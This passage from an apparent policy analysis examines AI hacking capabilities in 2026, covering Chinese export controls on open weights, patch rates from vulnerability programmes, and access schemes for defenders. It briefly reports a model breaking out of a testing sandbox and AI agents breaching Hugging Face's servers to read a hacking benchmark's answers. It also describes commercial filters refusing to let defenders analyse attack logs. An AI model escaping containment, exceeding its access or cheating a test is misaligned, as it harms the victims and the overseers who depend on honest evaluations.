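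The main obstacle is probably the cost. K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.2, so just running it would take about three eight-chip servers, while GLM-5.2 fits on one. Retraining it would take many more. An amateur couldn't do this, but a state service could. Most criminal groups probably wouldn't bother while GLM-5.3 is free and needs much less work. But only one group has to succeed, because it can publish the retrained weights for everyone else.

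Moonshot's published comparison doesn't show whether an outsider could restore the skill, since it covers only two versions that the company trained itself. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

### Safety, state advantage and sales

Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying it wants to keep AI-made malicious code from "non-state actors or malicious entities". This is worth taking seriously because such code could be used against China too, Moonshot accepted a lower score on its own test, and its Kimi K3 model had earlier broken out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

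But the treatment of open releases doesn't fit well with a policy aimed mainly at criminals. A Chinese developer would need to get a licence to let a bank in Jakarta run a restricted model on its own servers, but could use an automatic licence to publish the same weights for anyone to download, including ransomware gangs.

State advantage explains more of the draft. According to ChinaTalk, the list has in recent years mostly named technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage, such as rare-earth processing. The new entries include solar cells and advanced chip design, which have little to do with hacking. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, welcomes the controls as a way to protect national assets and gain bargaining power against American limits on chips. Charles Li, the TeamT5 analyst, thinks Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as "strategic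 assets".

Chinese developers have commercial reasons both to publish their weights and to withhold them. Publishing lost them revenue but gained them users and trust abroad, and the automatic licence protects that strategy. But a company that already has users may prefer to charge them, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which will be expensive to train. Alibaba might have kept its new weights private even without concerns about hacking.

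I expect developers to keep up restraint that requires little sacrifice, such as a two-week delay. They are less likely to keep withholding a whole model. If Alibaba did so for money, it could reverse that decision as soon as a competitor's free model started taking its customers.

### Attackers inside China

Export controls restrict what leaves China, so they don't limit hackers who work there. Many of the groups in the published case reports are Chinese, and several have links to the state. The version of K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5% shows that Moonshot can build the stronger model whenever it wants. Chinese intelligence services could ask for that version, or for the Qwen weights that Alibaba kept private, though the public record doesn't show whether they have.

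The Chinese authorities are meanwhile encouraging this capability at home. In October a state research institute published its first evaluation of AI systems that find software flaws, with 12 requirements on matters such as accuracy and automation. Tulongfeng, a system from the Chinese security company 360, was the first to pass, according to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). The company had claimed in June that Tulongfeng matched Mythos, though nobody had verified this.

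If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best model weights, criminals in other countries would lose their easiest substitute, while China's own security services would be unaffected. Foreign criminals could still try the developers' online services, which the draft controls do not cover. There they would face a filter and the risk of a ban, as they do with Claude.

### Suppliers in other countries

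Neither the Chinese draft nor US law would normally stop a developer in a third country from publishing a model it trained itself. The French company Mistral has published the weights of many of its models. It is not the most urgent concern, because the open-weight models that testers rated best at hacking in 2026 were Chinese. But training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, and after the June order President Macron promised French developers more money.

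A new supplier could also start from an existing model. GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone modify and share the model, so a company in India or Brazil could train it further and publish the result. Beijing also promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which could give developers in member countries access to newer Chinese technology.

Voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose nine developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back for a year. The chance that all nine do so is 39%. A common rule would help, because a developer that held back its weights would no longer lose users to one that published.

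### Prospects for a joint limit

In its answers, the Commerce Ministry calls for talks with other countries about the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of control over it. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI. Both governments say they fear criminals having these tools, so they share at least one interest.

The American and Chinese governments might agree, for instance, that developers will test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights, and wait a fixed number of months if it scores above a certain level. Each government could check the other's compliance fairly easily, because it could download and test the published models. American testers have already done this with GLM-5.2 without needing China's permission. The 10^26 compute threshold is also common ground, since Beijing chose the same figure that President Biden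 used in 2023, but it doesn't measure hacking ability, so a limit on hacking would need a separate test.

A limit on what either state's own hackers may use looks much less likely. Neither government could inspect the other's intelligence services, and neither has shown any wish to give up the capability. The dispute over chips could also stall a narrower agreement. Beijing promised countermeasures after Washington restricted rented computing in November, and it could withdraw the concession of an automatic licence for open releases, or trade it for chips.

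## Evidence from defenders: what the delay is worth

Testers mostly estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so restrictions on a closed model can rarely give defenders more time than that. Project Glasswing's first partners got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early November they had had it for almost seven months, and public records show roughly how much they had fixed.

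### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

In Glasswing's first month, about 50 of its partner companies found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own code, according to Anthropic's 22 May update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the partners had fixed overall, but Mozilla's result suggests that a company with its own security staff can fix flaws as fast as it finds them.

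Anthropic also searches open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Repairs there have been much slower. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from the current version of that dashboard (Anthropic (2026)):

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
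|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed that 6,009 were real. The models find possible flaws much faster than the firms can check them, so Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this check.

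In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked Anthropic to slow down. Overload can explain why so many of the May reports would still be open in November, well after the 90-day period had ended.

Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because it can include only flaws that have been patched, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then.

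### Doubts about the counts

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, is the most persistent critic of these numbers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than two months earlier, in September. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws over the same period.

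The ledger probably misses some fixes, since it lists a flaw's details only after the disclosure period ends. Garrity has found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Even if the dashboard's higher figure of 629 fixes is right, maintainers have patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

Garrity also points to about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. He is probably misreading them, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. But the same page supports his doubts about the claim that 94% of checked findings proved real, because that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

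Unchecked vulnerability reports can waste a lot of maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

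In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this by listing a hash for each finding, a short code computed from the text of the report. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed, though this doesn't show whether the flaw matters.

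VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws. Garrity sees this as a reason to doubt that Mythos's discoveries were so dangerous. But the number would also be low if the programme got flaws fixed before attackers found them, and the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI has reported far larger numbers for Codex Security, its tool for scanning customers' code. OpenAI said that by 22 June, people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The smaller number is better evidence because a person looked at each finding. Neither number can be compared directly with Glasswing's, because companies can change their own code without persuading a volunteer to accept a patch.

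OpenAI's open-source programme, Patch the Planet, is a fairer comparison. The security firm Trail of Bits assigns an engineer to each project for a week to check the model's findings and write fixes. The programme's first week produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). A later count on its website lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, with 679 patches written and 472 accepted (Trail of Bits).

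So maintainers had accepted fixes for 23% of the issues, compared with 12% of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source reports. The programmes chose different projects and may count issues differently, so the two rates aren't precisely comparable. But a maintainer can plausibly deal with a finished patch sooner than with a bare report. OpenAI cites a study of widely used projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the year's new code.

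Governments have had some success too. Poland's national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. OpenAI reports that the team then confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed.

### How long installation takes

A patch doesn't protect an organisation until it is installed. Verizon's annual security report studied how more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 handled flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch such a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. They fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

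The median organisation had 16 of these most urgent flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The figures mostly predate Mythos, and the workload will grow again if AI keeps finding flaws faster.

Repair also slows down after a quick start. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* also cites the Verizon report's finding that 60% to 70% of cases were still open after a week and 35% after 28 days. If we take 65% as the first-week figure, the half-life (the time to repair half of what remains) was about 11 days in the first week and about 24 days over the next three weeks. The machines left at the end are the hardest to fix. Some are old devices whose makers no longer issue patches, so more preparation time cannot get them repaired, and their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

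### How soon attacks begin

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the software's maker has announced it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 23% of the exploited flaws the company recorded in the first half of 2026 showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication. The share was 29% in 2025, so it isn't clearly rising.

Attackers are exploiting the other flaws sooner. The median time between a flaw being published and appearing on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80. If organisations repair half of the remaining affected systems every 43 days, they would have repaired about 72% by day 80, but none by the day of publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

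Keeping Mythos from attackers does little to slow attacks on published flaws. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and weaker models can often write the exploit, as the small version of GLM-5.3 did for about $20. Each patch that Glasswing produces therefore protects people who install it quickly but may expose those who don't.

### How much of the lag defenders use

To apply the theory section's repair formula to open-source software, we need two half-lives, one for writing the patch and one for installing it.

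Maintainers patched 532 of Anthropic's reported flaws between 22 May and 2 November, or about 3.2 a day, while the backlog of unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to 4,460. If the backlog grew steadily, it averaged about 3,000, so maintainers patched roughly 0.11% of it each day. At that rate, unpatched flaws have a half-life of about 21 months. For installing patches, Verizon's median of 43 days can serve as the half-life.

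| Stage | Complete after 4 months | Complete after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch that already exists | 86% | 97% |
| Writing a patch for a reported open-source flaw | 12% | 21% |
| Writing the patch, then installing it | 7% | 15% |
| The same, if maintainers write patches twice as fast | 13% | 28% |

The last row may be closer to the truth. Many of the unpatched reports could be false alarms, as happened at curl. If most reports arrived in the autumn, maintainers have also had less time than the calculation assumes. On the other hand, the table leaves out the possible flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone. The installation figures are also optimistic, because organisations never fully repaired many of the flaws in Verizon's study.

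By this estimate, a delay of four to seven months lets users of open-source software install patches for between 7% and 28% of reported flaws. The share would be much higher for a product like Firefox, whose maker writes patches almost immediately. Cutting the half-life for writing patches from 21 months to three would raise the seven-month figure from 15% to about 65%. No plausible extension of the delay would raise it as much, so the best use of money during the delay is probably to pay people to check reports and write patches.

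### Who gets left out

Vetted access began with large companies. Glasswing's expansion in June brought in power, water and healthcare organisations, but it reached just over 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries. OpenAI's government partners at that point were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the institutions of the European Union, with no poor countries among them.

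Lacking access to the best AI models matters less for organisations that only use other people's software. A small clinic in a country without access can still install security fixes for Firefox. But nobody outside will check the clinic's own booking system or network setup. A local software company that sells to a hundred such clinics may be in the worst position, because it has its own code to check for vulnerabilities and perhaps no way to use the best models for this.

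Anthropic offers the fullest access to operators of critical infrastructure that meet strict security requirements. The requirements protect the model from theft, but they favour organisations that already have good security.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Safety filters can also stop defenders during an attack. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents turned out to be running on OpenAI's models and used the break-in to read the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test.

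At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack. Its security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

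Hugging Face doesn't name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords in the logs from reaching an outside company.

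The filter probably did Hugging Face little harm, because the company had the staff and hardware to run GLM-5.2. A hospital under attack might have neither. The case also complicates the argument for stopping open-weight releases, since attackers can use GLM-5.2 in place of American models, but it also helped a defender whose requests the American filters had blocked.

### Ways to let more defenders in

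Vetted access could solve this problem if defenders sign up in advance. Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers this kind of work, but even a decision within two days is too slow for a company that applies after an intruder gets in.

Another approach is to share the model's findings without giving people direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 since 21 August. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, which could help customers too small to run such scans themselves.

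This gives attackers less than direct access would, but a list of flaws is still useful to them. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own. If its ownership checks are weak, a front company could submit a copy of an open-source program and learn about flaws it could use to attack the program's users.

Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate that work. The credits pay for AI use, but maintainers mainly lack people to review the results. Maintainers can request a scan from Anthropic's Open Source Security Scanner, launched in October, but they have to check the findings themselves, which could add to the backlog at a project like curl. Patch the Planet's engineers do this checking, but the programme had reached only 72 codebases, while Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects.

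Staged release is meant to let defenders use each new capability before attackers can. In 2026, many defenders had to wait for a Mythos-class model and got little or no head start with it. Enterprise customers could not scan with Mythos 5 until August, the month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Individuals could not apply for the new Defense Access until October, and by then anyone could download GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits in Anthropic's test. Defenders outside Glasswing did have other capable models from the spring onwards, including GPT-5.5.
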